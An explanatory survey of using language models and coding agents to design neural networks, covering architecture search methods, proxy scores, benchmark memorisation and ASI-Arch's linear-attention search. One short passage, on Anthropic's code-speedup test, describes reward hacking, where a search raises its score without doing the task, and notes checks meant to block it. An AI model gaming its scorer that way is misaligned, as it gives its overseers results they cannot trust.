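# Using generative models to design neural networks and build software

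## What is being automated, and the terms needed to follow it

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, pictures or program code after training on large collections of examples. The most important kind here is the language model, which continues a piece of text one fragment at a time. Program code is text, so a language model can write programs. Engineers also describe neural networks in code, so a language model can write new neural networks, including candidates for the next generation of language models. AI companies and university groups now use language models for both jobs. If the resulting systems are better at this work than their predecessors, they can speed up the next round. Researchers call this prospect recursive self-improvement.

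### A small network, taken apart

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, into ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. This is the task set by CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures that much of the research in this field uses for testing. A chain of three layers will do a passable job. The first layer slides 16 filters, each 3 pixels by 3, across the picture and records how well every patch matches every filter. The second does the same to the first layer's output, with 32 filters. After each of these two layers, a pooling step halves the width and height of the output. The last layer connects the remaining 2,048 numbers to ten outputs, one per class, and the class with the highest output is the program's answer.

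That description is the architecture. It specifies the layers, their sizes and how they connect. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes such a chain as a composition of functions, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input. The architecture contains no information about frogs. What the network learns about them is stored in its weights, 25,578 adjustable numbers in this example, which start out random. The data are the labelled photographs. The training code processes the photographs in batches and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It has its own settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of passes through the data. Changing 32 filters to 64 creates a new architecture, whose weights the training code must learn from the beginning.

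White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, keep the same four things apart when they define the automated version of the problem. Given a set A of permitted architectures, a dataset, a training pipeline and a budget, find the architecture a in A with the lowest value of

L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a).

Here w stands for the weights, L_train for the error on the training pictures, and L_val for the error on pictures held back from training. The search for an architecture contains a search for weights, because judging an architecture requires training it first. Most of the computation goes into this training.

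### Architecture search before language models

Researchers have worked on neural architecture search (NAS) since at least the late 1980s. Elsken and colleagues divide it into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of designs under consideration. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which made the field popular, allowed four filter heights, four filter widths and four filter counts per layer, giving 64 options for one layer and about 10^27 for a chain of fifteen layers. People choose what the space includes, and White and colleagues explain that a small space with many hand-picked decisions makes a good design easy to find but a truly novel one unlikely.

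The search strategy picks the next candidate, and performance estimation scores it. Full training gives the most reliable score but takes the longest, so many searches use a proxy score, a quick early measurement such as accuracy after a few passes through the data. Proxy scores can mislead. Li and Talwalkar (2019) retrained four winning designs for longer in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, and the designs' ranking changed between 300 and 3,600 passes.

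Zoph and Le's strategy was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. A controller, itself a small neural network, wrote out a design as a string of choices: filter height, filter width, number of filters, then the next layer. Ordinary code built that network, trained it for 50 passes and turned its accuracy on held-back pictures into a reward. The controller's own weights then moved in the direction

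(1/m) Σ_k Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t | earlier choices) × (R_k − b),

where m is the number of designs in the batch, a_t is the t-th choice in design k, R_k is that design's reward and b is a running average of past results. Put plainly, the choices in a design that beat the average became more likely, and the choices in a poor design became less likely.

The search trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics chips. White and colleagues say the run took two weeks, while Elsken and colleagues say three to four. Its best design misclassified 4.47% of the test pictures. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. That roughly matched the work of human experts, whose comparable design had an error of 3.74% and whose best design in the comparison had an error of 3.46%.

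In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The search starts by training 100 random designs. Each cycle draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate one, makes one random change to the copy (a different operation or connection), trains the result and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest design, however accurate, which stops the search from settling too early on one family of designs. A run trained 20,000 models and took about a week on 450 graphics chips. In five runs of each method, evolution found more accurate designs than reinforcement learning early on, but the two reached similar accuracy by the end. Both did slightly better than random search. Elsken and colleagues give errors of about 3.5% for the first two methods and about 4% for random search.

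Random search, which draws designs blindly, trains them and keeps the best, is harder to beat than it sounds. According to White and colleagues, the best of k random designs will on average reach the top 100/k percent of the space. The best of a hundred is therefore around the top 1%, which is usually good enough in a space where experts have already weeded out the bad designs. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) adds that performance tends to depend on only a few of the settings, and random draws cover those few better than a regular grid does. Li and Talwalkar added a rule for abandoning weak candidates early and got an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, then a leading method. DARTS, another leading method, still did better. They also checked twelve NAS papers from major conferences and could not reproduce any of them exactly from the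 published materials.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) used an even weaker baseline, the average randomly drawn design rather than the best of several. It compared eight search methods with this baseline on five datasets, and most were seldom much better. The researchers then fully trained 214 random designs from one popular search space, and every one scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. The training recipe mattered far more. Switching from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate changed accuracy by over three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method on the same images was 0.69. Much of the improvement that the field had credited to search came from people improving the training code.

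How far this criticism holds depends on the search space. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested random search on NAS-Bench-101, a public table of some 423,000 designs with precomputed results. Even after 2,000 trained models, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy, against 94.18% for the best possible pick, and White and colleagues cite other work in which random search does poorly in large and varied spaces. A language model writing free-form code has about the largest space there is, and nobody knows how to draw a random program from it that trains. The worry behind the criticism still applies, though. Before crediting a search with a good design, one wants to know what a simpler method would have found with the same training recipe and budget.

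### Propose, run, score, repeat

Most newer systems replace the controller, or the random change, with a language model that writes code. A program called a scorer runs the code and grades it automatically, and the grade influences the next attempt.

Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, built a small version of this process. Their prompt asks a language model for the code of a network that takes 32-by-32 pictures, returns ten outputs and has at most 500,000 weights. A checking program rejects code that will not parse, build or process a dummy picture. The remaining networks train for one pass through the data. The team collects designs that reach 40% accuracy and are not near-copies of earlier ones, then trains the language model further on that collection before the next round. Over 22 rounds, about half of the proposals were valid. Average accuracy after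 the single pass rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the eighteenth. The team was studying the language model as a generator of designs and used accuracy after one pass as a proxy for accuracy after full training, so they do not claim that the fully trained designs would beat human ones.

In their system, the grades change the language model's weights. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and put the grades into the model's next prompt. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) does this with a leaderboard. One language model proposes up to eight designs, a second writes the code, and each candidate trains for 30% of its planned passes. The first model then receives the updated leaderboard and writes up what worked before it proposes again.

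The loop can be used on more than architectures. ASI-Arch ran it on the layers that language models use to process text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests each new model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make that code faster by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. The loop needs a scorer that measures the right thing, though. If the score can rise without the task getting done, a persistent search will often find a way to raise it, which researchers call reward hacking. The check that rewritten code still gives correct results is meant to block the easiest way to do this.

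### What a coding agent adds

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. If it returns a program, a person has to copy the program into a file, run it, and paste any error message back to the model. A coding agent automates these steps. It combines the model with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools for actions such as opening a file, changing a line or running a command. When the model's output contains a tool request, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats for as many steps as the task takes. Scaffolds usually also hold standing instructions and some form of memory.

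Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, traces the change inside one company. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot. They then had agents that edited whole files, and now have agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In Khalid and colleagues' search loop, the researchers wrote the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out one of them, whereas an agent can decide to look at the data first, test part of an idea, or give up on it.

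### Who chooses what

"AI did the research" can mean very different things. Anthropic offers a useful way to separate them, based on how its employees' jobs change with experience. A newcomer carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people choose the goal, such as what the team should build next quarter.

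Zoph and Le's controller worked at the level of the specified task. People set the goal (accuracy on CIFAR-10), the search space and the scorer, and the controller chose architectures from that space. Jeong and colleagues also automated part of the method by having a language model design the search space, which a conventional NAS algorithm then explores. The researchers still chose the 17 tasks and the measure of success.

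The boundaries are blurry, because any specified task leaves small decisions open and any large goal can be broken into smaller ones. As a rough test, if people wrote the scorer, then people chose the goal, however inventive the machine's methods were. Choosing goals well takes what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems, ideas and results deserve more work. Anthropic reports that its own models still have large gaps in this area.

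### Why a fast step need not make a fast project

Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole by less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the amount. If a share p of the original working time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a project of 100 hours in which AI does 80 hours' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 do not move, and the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. With infinitely fast AI the 20 hours would still be there, so the gain can never exceed 5. Anthropic reports running into this itself: as more code moved through the company, human review of the code became a bottleneck.

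The p in the formula is a share of time. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that figure is a share of lines. It can't be substituted for p, since typing may have been a small part of the engineers' day. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which may change once some of it takes almost no time.

The values of p and s in real AI research have to be measured, and several kinds of evidence bear on them. Search experiments and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading) show what a model can do when someone has already specified the task and the scorer. A case report establishes that something happened at least once, possibly under favourable conditions. Studies that randomly assign developers to work with or without AI tools can show that the tools caused a difference in speed, but only for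 those developers and that generation of tools. Companies can measure p and s within their own research, but they also choose the measure and have a stake in how the results are interpreted. An outside assessor has less of a stake but usually less access. Economic models calculate how fast AI progress as a whole would go if the measured quantities had particular values, but they add no new observations.

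## How language models search for neural network designs

Several university groups have built small search systems in which a language model generates the candidate networks. Most use the same image-classification tasks as the older searches, so the results are easy to compare. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, ran their search on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for home computers. They kept the language model's weights fixed and passed the results of each attempt back through the prompt. They tried three models, all with 7 billion weights or fewer according to the abstract, although the body of the paper calls one of them, GLM-5, a "large generalist".

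### One cycle, step by step

The whole search fits in a few lines:

```
best_code, best_score = none, 0
memory, advice = empty, none

repeat up to 2,000 times:
    code = generate(best_code, advice)
    if code builds and handles dummy pictures:
        result = accuracy after one pass of training
        if result > best_score:
            best_code, best_score = code, result
    else:
        result = error message
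    memory = last five of (memory + (advice, result))
    advice = diagnose(best_code, best_score, code, result, memory)

return best_code
```

Here `generate` and `diagnose` are two different prompts to the same language model.

The generate prompt first gives the model the role of a "visionary deep learning architect". It then describes the task and provides the code of the best network so far, along with the advice from the previous cycle. The model must reply with a complete network written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for building neural networks. It can use any layers and connect them in any way, so the search space is every network the model can write.

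Much of the code the language model writes doesn't run, so an ordinary program tests each network on dummy images before training, as in Khalid and colleagues' system. If the network crashes or returns the wrong number of outputs, the diagnose prompt includes an error message instead of a score.

A network that passes this check is trained for one pass over the real pictures with fixed settings, and its accuracy after that is the proxy score. The paper calls this score test accuracy in one place and validation accuracy in another. If the search chose designs by their accuracy on the test pictures, the winning score somewhat overstates how accurate that design would be on new pictures.

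The diagnose prompt contains the best code, the latest code, the results of each and the memory. Each memory entry records a problem that the model identified, the change it suggested and the outcome. The memory includes failed attempts to help the model avoid repeating them. Because the memory holds only five entries, the prompt does not keep growing over the 2,000 cycles.

The search keeps one design at a time and replaces it only when a new one scores higher. It can easily settle on one family of designs because, unlike Real and colleagues' method, it has no rule for removing old ones. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a looser rule, which picks the next design to modify from the five most accurate so far in a search of 100 trials, or from the top 25 in a search of 500.

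Gu and colleagues' full run of 2,000 cycles takes about 18 hours, or roughly half a minute per cycle.

### What the rise from 28% to 69% means

With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model specialised in program code, the first working network scored 28.2% on CIFAR-10 after its single pass, and the best network of the run scored 69.2%. Of the 2,000 proposals, 1,519 worked. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, produced only 376 working networks in 2,000 attempts but reached a higher score, rising from 50.0% to 71.5%. GLM-5 rose from 43.2% to 62.0% in 100 cycles, when the team stopped the run to save money. The models did less well on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, Qwen gained 2.7 percentage points over 2,000 cycles. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, DeepSeek-Coder produced 13 working networks in 2,000 attempts.

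Each of these gains is measured from the first working design to the best of many. The best of 1,519 designs will beat the first even if the search learns nothing, and Gu and colleagues did not run a random search to measure how much of the gain comes from this. But the typical design also improved during the DeepSeek-Coder run on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between a design's position in the run and its accuracy was 0.75, where 1 would mean that every design beat the one before it.

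The team also ran the search without the memory, and again without the best code in the prompt, and reports that both versions stagnated or got worse. However, the run without memory did once produce a design with about 66% accuracy, which the team treats as a lucky find that the search promptly lost. The purpose of a search is to find the best design, even if later designs in the run are worse. By that standard, the memory added about three points on CIFAR-10, which could be chance.

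None of these figures is the accuracy of a fully trained network. Even the random designs that Yang and colleagues fully trained scored over 96%. The winning designs from Gu and colleagues' search might do as well or much worse, but the team leaves retraining them to future work.

### How far to trust a proxy score

Scoring networks after one training pass favours those that learn quickly, which need not be the ones that end up most accurate. Baghel, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement*, measured how much this can distort a comparison. Their language models wrote training recipes for a weak network, using a prompt that contained either that network's record alone or also the record of a more successful relative. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a recipe written with both records led one written with the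 single record by 57 percentage points after one pass. After five passes the lead was only 0.3 points, with both recipes between 89% and 90%, so the early gap reflected faster learning. On CIFAR-10, the lead grew from 28 points to 41.

The two CIFAR-10 recipes show why the amount of training in a pass can vary. They used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and differed mainly in batch size, 64 pictures against 512. The training code adjusts the weights about 704 times per pass with the small batches and 88 times with the large ones. The extra adjustments could make the small-batch recipe look better early on, but Baghel and colleagues did not run the experiment that would isolate batch size as the cause. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same recipe throughout, though an architecture can still win their search by learning fast and then levelling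 off.

Some searches skip training and use zero-cost proxies, which score an untrained network, for instance from how its random starting weights respond to data. Gu and colleagues cite rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.82 between the strongest proxies and trained accuracy. *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) combined thirteen proxies in a small prediction model and got about 0.90. These correlations are calculated across good and bad designs, but a search needs the ranking to hold among the best few. *CoLLM-NAS* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2025) found that the accuracy predictor in an established search method was unreliable for telling the top designs apart, and measured each candidate's accuracy directly instead.

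Another safeguard, which takes more compute, is to use the proxy only to make a shortlist. Jeong and colleagues train the eight best of their partly trained candidates on the full schedule and choose among those by their scores on held-back data. This does not always select the best design. On a task called Language, their search cut the proxy error from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the design it selected had a final test error of 0.85%, compared with 0.32% for the first design the language model proposed.

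### From free code to menus, digits and slots

The use of language models to make the changes in an evolutionary search dates back to two systems from 2023, EvoPrompting and LLMatic. According to Li and colleagues, both had a language model alter and combine the code of existing networks, and LLMatic also deliberately kept a varied collection of designs. Unrestricted code allows the widest range of designs, but many candidates are invalid and each valid one must be trained separately. Zhu and colleagues put the time for an LLMatic search at 17 days on one graphics chip.

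The required answer format greatly affects how often a model's answers work. In a small trial with a 1.3-billion-weight model, Baghel and colleagues got no valid candidates out of 16 when they requested complete code, 14 when they requested changes to particular lines, and 16 when the model only had to fill in fixed fields. Much of the later work restricts the model's answers in similar ways.

Li and colleagues build designs from a fixed set of options. In NAS-Bench-201, one of their test beds, each design is a small network block with six connections. Each connection takes one of five options: nothing, the input unchanged, 1-by-1 filters, 3-by-3 filters or averaging, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 designs. Like NAS-Bench-101, NAS-Bench-201 is a public table of precomputed results. Li and colleagues use two language models. A Navigator reads the results so far and writes a search strategy in ordinary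 language, and a Generator turns the strategy into designs. A conventional program rejects invalid designs and duplicates.

For larger menus, where no such table exists, they score candidates with a supernet, a single large network that contains every design on the menu as a part. Once the supernet is trained, each candidate uses the weights of its part and needs no separate training.

Gu and colleagues' experiments with memory complicate their account. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the search worked best when neither model kept its earlier exchanges and the Navigator received only the latest feedback. On harder data, the search improved when the Navigator kept its earlier exchanges. Giving the Generator a memory led to a growing number of invalid designs.

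Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Searcher*, go further and strip out the meaning of the options by replacing each with a digit. A NAS-Bench-201 design might read 333123, where 3 stands for 3-by-3 filters. The prompt lists earlier digit strings with their accuracies, followed by several untested strings, and the model picks the most promising untested one. The team trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 228,000 such exercises. When they trained it to write new strings instead of choosing among given ones, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 72.96% to 69.51%.

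Digits work for any task with a list of options, including speech recognition and translation, but they leave out information the model could use. After further training on 1,000 examples that named the operations, the same system reached 73.51% on CIFAR-100, the best score available in the benchmark, but did slightly worse than before on translation and speech.

Zhu and colleagues wanted a range of networks, from very fast to very accurate, but GPT-4.1 kept proposing similar, familiar designs. Telling it to vary the speed helped only partly. To reduce the repetition, they divided the possible designs by hand into six groups, mostly according to how many layers of 3-by-3 filters a design contains, and ran a separate search in each group. Between rounds, the language model also updates a list of design rules, for example by removing a rule that averaging always improves accuracy. A search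 takes about three minutes, but this depends on speed measurements that others had already made and on a predictor that the team had trained beforehand.

In Jeong and colleagues' system, a language model first looks for a good network design by writing free-form code. It then marks up to 20 places in that design (the seed) as slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. An ordinary evolutionary search then looks for the best combination, leaving the network's overall plan, such as its depth, mostly unchanged. An early version made every operation a slot, which gave up to 10^90 combinations, far too many to search.

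### What the language model adds to the search

NAS-Bench-201 allows the cleanest comparison because every method can look up the same scores. Li and colleagues let each method try 100 designs and averaged the results of ten runs. The figures are test accuracies in percent. ImageNet-16-120 is a set of very small images in 120 classes.

| Search method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
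| Random search | 93.83 | 71.52 | 45.37 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.94 | 71.78 | 45.95 |
| Evolution | 94.21 | 72.71 | 46.42 |
| Two language models | 94.37 | 73.44 | 46.79 |
| Best design available | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

The language models beat evolution on all three datasets, by 0.16 to 0.73 points. There was little room for improvement, since random search already gets within about two points of the best design on each dataset. On full-size ImageNet photographs, using supernets, the language models found designs 0.1 to 0.6 points better than evolution's after trying 250 candidates, while evolution tried 1,000 or more. So when people have already put together a good set of options to search, the language model mostly saves time.

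According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o without special training could not beat random search on a larger set of possible designs for image generators. Their own trained model usually does beat it, scoring 72.96% on CIFAR-100 against 72.07% for random search and 71.81% for evolution, though evolution was marginally better than their model on speech recognition. To test whether their model uses the earlier results in its prompt, they shuffled the accuracies among the designs. Its CIFAR-100 score fell to 71.89%, about the level of random search, which is good evidence that the model uses those results and that most of its advantage depends on them.

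In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the language model mattered less than the six compartments into which people had divided the search space. They measured each search by hypervolume, the area of an accuracy-against-speed chart that its designs cover, where higher is better. The full system scored 0.978. It scored 0.843 with an ordinary evolutionary step in place of the language model, and 0.516 with the language model but without the compartments. The team does not report ordinary evolution without compartments, so the results don't show whether the language model helps or hurts when it searches the whole space at once.

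By contrast, the language model has a larger role in Jeong and colleagues' work, because it decides what to search. The system beat the published results, including those of networks designed by experts, on 11 of 17 tasks, although the comparison used only one run per task. The language model's seed network alone beat them on 10 tasks. To see how much the seed mattered, the team replaced it with a standard published network and let the slot search improve that. On CIFARTile, a task with tiled pictures, the standard network reached an error of 21.99%, compared with 11.20% for the language model's seed after the same number of trials.

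The menus of design options also made good search spaces. Random search over them reached an error of 11.28% on CIFARTile in 160 trials, while random search over a general-purpose space from earlier work reached 69.10% in 1,000 trials. The choice of search method hardly mattered within these menus, and evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks.

Conventional search added a more modest improvement. The language model's proposals improved quickly and then stalled, and on several tasks, switching to the slot search at that point worked better than asking for more proposals. But over ten repeated runs on six tasks, the slot search significantly improved results, in the statistical sense, on three and slightly worsened the average on the other three. Building the menu also requires a capable model. With the open-weight Qwen3.6, some slot modules were defective, and the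 slot search worsened the result on five of the six tasks.

Better training code explained much of the apparent progress in older architecture search, so Jeong and colleagues checked whether it also explained their results. They froze the language model's first architecture and spent 160 trials tuning only its training recipe. On CIFARTile, this reduced the error from 69.64% to 57.23%, while changing both the architecture and the recipe reduced it to 11.20%. Architecture mattered more than the recipe on five of the six tasks, all except Language.

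Part of language models' advantage over conventional methods probably comes from better starting guesses. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) compares a language model with TPE, a standard optimiser that fits a statistical model to past trials, on adapting networks that approximate the solutions of physics equations. The language model had the lower error in five of six comparisons, even though it got 20 trials and TPE got 25. Every method made most of its improvement early, as one would expect if good starting guesses decide the outcome, but the optimisers might have improved further with more trials.

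Baghel and colleagues tried to measure separately how much a good example helps and how much the language model adds by adapting it. They started with a weak network that classified 12.54% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, barely better than guessing. From a database of past experiments, they picked a stronger network with a similar layout and put its code, recipe and accuracy in the prompt. The language model had 64 attempts with this example and 64 without. They also applied the stronger network's recipe unchanged to the weak network, without using a language model. In the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, copying the recipe beat the best attempt without the example by 18.7 points, and the language model's adapted recipe added another 7.8. On SVHN, copying did 3 points worse than the best attempt without the example because the copied learning rate was far too small for the network to learn much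 in one pass, and adapting the recipe added 59 points.

This split overstates the language model's contribution. Copying yields a single candidate, whereas the adapted recipe is the best of many attempts, and nobody tested an equal number of random changes to the copied recipe. The 59 points also come from one-pass scores on SVHN, the dataset where longer training erased nearly all of the lead over recipes written without an example. With OlympicCoder, another of the three language models, the example lowered the best score in all three settings.

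The models also explored little. In one follow-up, 121 working outputs contained only five different recipes. Varying the quality of the example left 22 of 24 outputs unchanged. Another limitation is that the strongest results here concern training recipes, so they provide little evidence about whether language models can adapt an architecture.

### Have the models memorised the benchmarks?

Comparing search methods on public tables such as NAS-Bench-201 takes little computation, but the results are suspect for language models. The table dates from 2020, so a model's training data may well have included its designs and accuracies, or papers that discuss them. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that does well on the benchmark is searching effectively or reproducing memorized answers.

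Li and colleagues drew ten designs from NAS-Bench-201 and had a Qwen3 model rank them by expected accuracy without seeing any scores. Over 40 trials, the average agreement with the true order was about 0.9 on Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of designs and equals 1 for a perfect match. The team interprets this as a sign that the model understands architectures, but memory of the benchmark would produce the same result. A rule of thumb might also recover most of the order, because the best design has four layers of 3-by-3 filters, the runner-up has three, and the worst has no working path from input to output and scores 10%, the same as guessing.

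The sample is also odd because its top design scores 94.37% on CIFAR-10, exactly the figure Li and colleagues give for the best of all 15,625 designs. The model picked this design in the vast majority of trials. If any design appears in papers on the benchmark more often than the others, it is likely to be this one.

Hu and colleagues represent operations as digits, which hides their names from the model. Shuffling the history also hurt the model's performance, which is evidence against pure recall, since a model that simply remembered good designs would do just as well with a shuffled history. But they trained the model on data from published architecture benchmarks, so its scores on translation and image generation, which that training did not cover, are more informative than its scores on CIFAR-10.

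A slightly different concern with free-form code is that the model may reproduce a well-known network from memory. Public repositories contain many networks for CIFAR-10, and a loop like Gu and colleagues' keeps whatever scores highest, even if the model memorized it.

As a stronger safeguard, Jeong and colleagues called seven of their 17 tasks TASK_X and gave the language model only the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the training objective and whether a higher or lower score was better. The model could run code to inspect the data, but it identified the data in only one case, a set of chess positions. The system had the best result on three of these seven blind tasks, compared with eight of the ten where the model knew the task. Familiarity could explain part of that gap, but so could stronger competition, because on the blind tasks the system had to beat whichever of six conventional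 search methods did best on each task.

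## Whether machine-found designs beat human ones in language models

A search can test thousands of small image classifiers because each one trains quickly. Language models take more computing to test, since even a very small one has to train on around a billion tokens (fragments of text) before its scores mean much. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,773 such experiments run by ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better linear-attention layers using about 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time. The paper reports 105 designs that beat the human-made layers the search started from.

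### The layer ASI-Arch tried to improve

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes, and updates it once per token. From each token the layer computes a key k, which determines where in the table to write, and a value v, which is what to write. Three layers designed by people differ mainly in the update:

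- Plain linear attention: S ← S + v kᵀ
- Mamba2: S ← a S + v kᵀ
- DeltaNet: S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

The plain version adds every new entry to the old ones, and the entries eventually become hard to tell apart. Mamba2 first multiplies the table by a number a between 0 and 1, so older entries fade. DeltaNet looks up S k, the value the table already holds under the key k, and writes only the correction, with β controlling its strength. A fourth layer, Gated DeltaNet, combines the two methods. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that with any of these layers, the model can no longer go back and retrieve an individual earlier token.

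### How one experiment runs

ASI-Arch divides the work among three roles, filled mainly by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The Researcher starts from one of the ten best designs so far and receives four more from the next forty, along with up to three notes from a library that the team distilled from about 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes the code for a new layer and explains the rationale. Other model calls reject proposals that only repeat an earlier idea and check for faults, such as a layer that has access to later tokens and could therefore copy the answers it is supposed to predict.

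The Engineer puts the layer into a language model with 20 million weights, trains it and tests it on 500 questions from each benchmark. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error message and tries again. A monitor stops any run that trains at less than half DeltaNet's speed. The system also discards any design whose training loss (its prediction error) is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because an improvement that large probably means the layer can see the text it is supposed to predict. The Analyzer then compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes up what seems to have helped. The shortcomings it lists determine which library notes the Researcher sees next.

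The score that decides which designs survive is

(1/3) × [squash(loss improvement) + squash(benchmark improvement) + judge].

The squash function flattens large gains so that no single measure dominates. The judge is a language model that rates each design for complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, on a scale where the team fixed DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at the maximum of 10. These ratings are subjective and make up a third of the score. The judge's influence grew during the run because, after about 900 experiments, the squash function had flattened most of the measured differences. Xu and colleagues intended this, to keep the search from optimizing a single measure.

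### From 1,773 experiments to five finalists

The first hurdle was low. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both the measurements and the judge's mark. The team retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights, and 105 of them came out ahead of both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. The paper calls these 105 state-of-the-art. Five went on to a final test with 1.3 billion weights and 15 billion tokens. For that test the team added six benchmarks that had played no part in the search. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

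| Design | Eight development tests | Six held-out tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
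| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beats DeltaNet by 0.34, which is the basis for the paper's claim of nearly three times Mamba2's gain. The ratio makes the result sound bigger than it is, since FusionGatedFIRNet leads Mamba2 by 0.63 points.

Gated DeltaNet's last place shows how easily such rankings can change. On the seven tests common to both sizes, it led DeltaNet by 0.94 points with 340 million weights and trailed by 0.88 with 1.3 billion. The whole deficit comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test on which it scored 6.6 points lower than DeltaNet.

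### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Every score in this funnel depends partly on luck. A design may happen to suit the test questions, or its training may have started from favorable random weights. Even if all N designs are equally good, the highest score will exceed the average, by an expected amount of at most σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the luck.

For bell-shaped noise the proof is short. Let M be the largest of the N noise draws and t any positive number. Then

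e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(t·M)] ≤ N · e^(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t = √(2 ln N)/σ minimizes the right-hand side. For 1,350 candidates the bound is 3.8σ, and the exact value is about 3.3σ.

With 500 questions per test, the standard deviation due to chance, σ, is about 2.2 points for one test and about 0.8 points for the average of eight. The luckiest of 1,350 equally good designs could then look up to three points better than the rest. This estimate is rough because designs that answer the same questions have some of their chance variation in common, which lowers the figure, while differences between training runs raise it.

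The paper's full list of 105 designs is consistent with such an effect. HyenaMAFR had the best test score at 20 million weights, 4.09 points above Gated DeltaNet. At 340 million weights its lead was 1.28 points, and more than half of the other designs did better. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, the best at 340 million, led Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at the smaller size. Some of this change in ranking may come from the change of scale, since a layer that helps a tiny model may not help a bigger one.

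Because the five finalists were retrained, any luck that helped them through the earlier rounds does not carry over to their final scores. Picking the best of the five still adds about 1.2σ to the top score on average. Averaging all five avoids this and gives a lead over DeltaNet of 0.56 points, which is still more than Mamba2's 0.34 but no longer three times as much.

Retraining doesn't correct for another bias, though. The same development tests guided the search at every size, so a design that happens to suit those tests will keep passing. The held-out tests are meant to check for this, and the winner's lead over DeltaNet falls from 1.52 points on the development tests to 0.25 on the held-out ones. It did better than DeltaNet on three of the six held-out tests and worse on the other three. Scores on one of them, QA4MRE, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies about 120 questions. Two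 more correct answers there would have put DeltaNet slightly ahead on average across the six tests.

The drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to overfitting, because Mamba2 shows the same pattern and nobody selected it on the development tests. Mamba2 was 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet on those tests and 0.13 behind on the held-out ones. The held-out tests may just be less sensitive to differences between layers, or DeltaNet's run may have been lucky on them.

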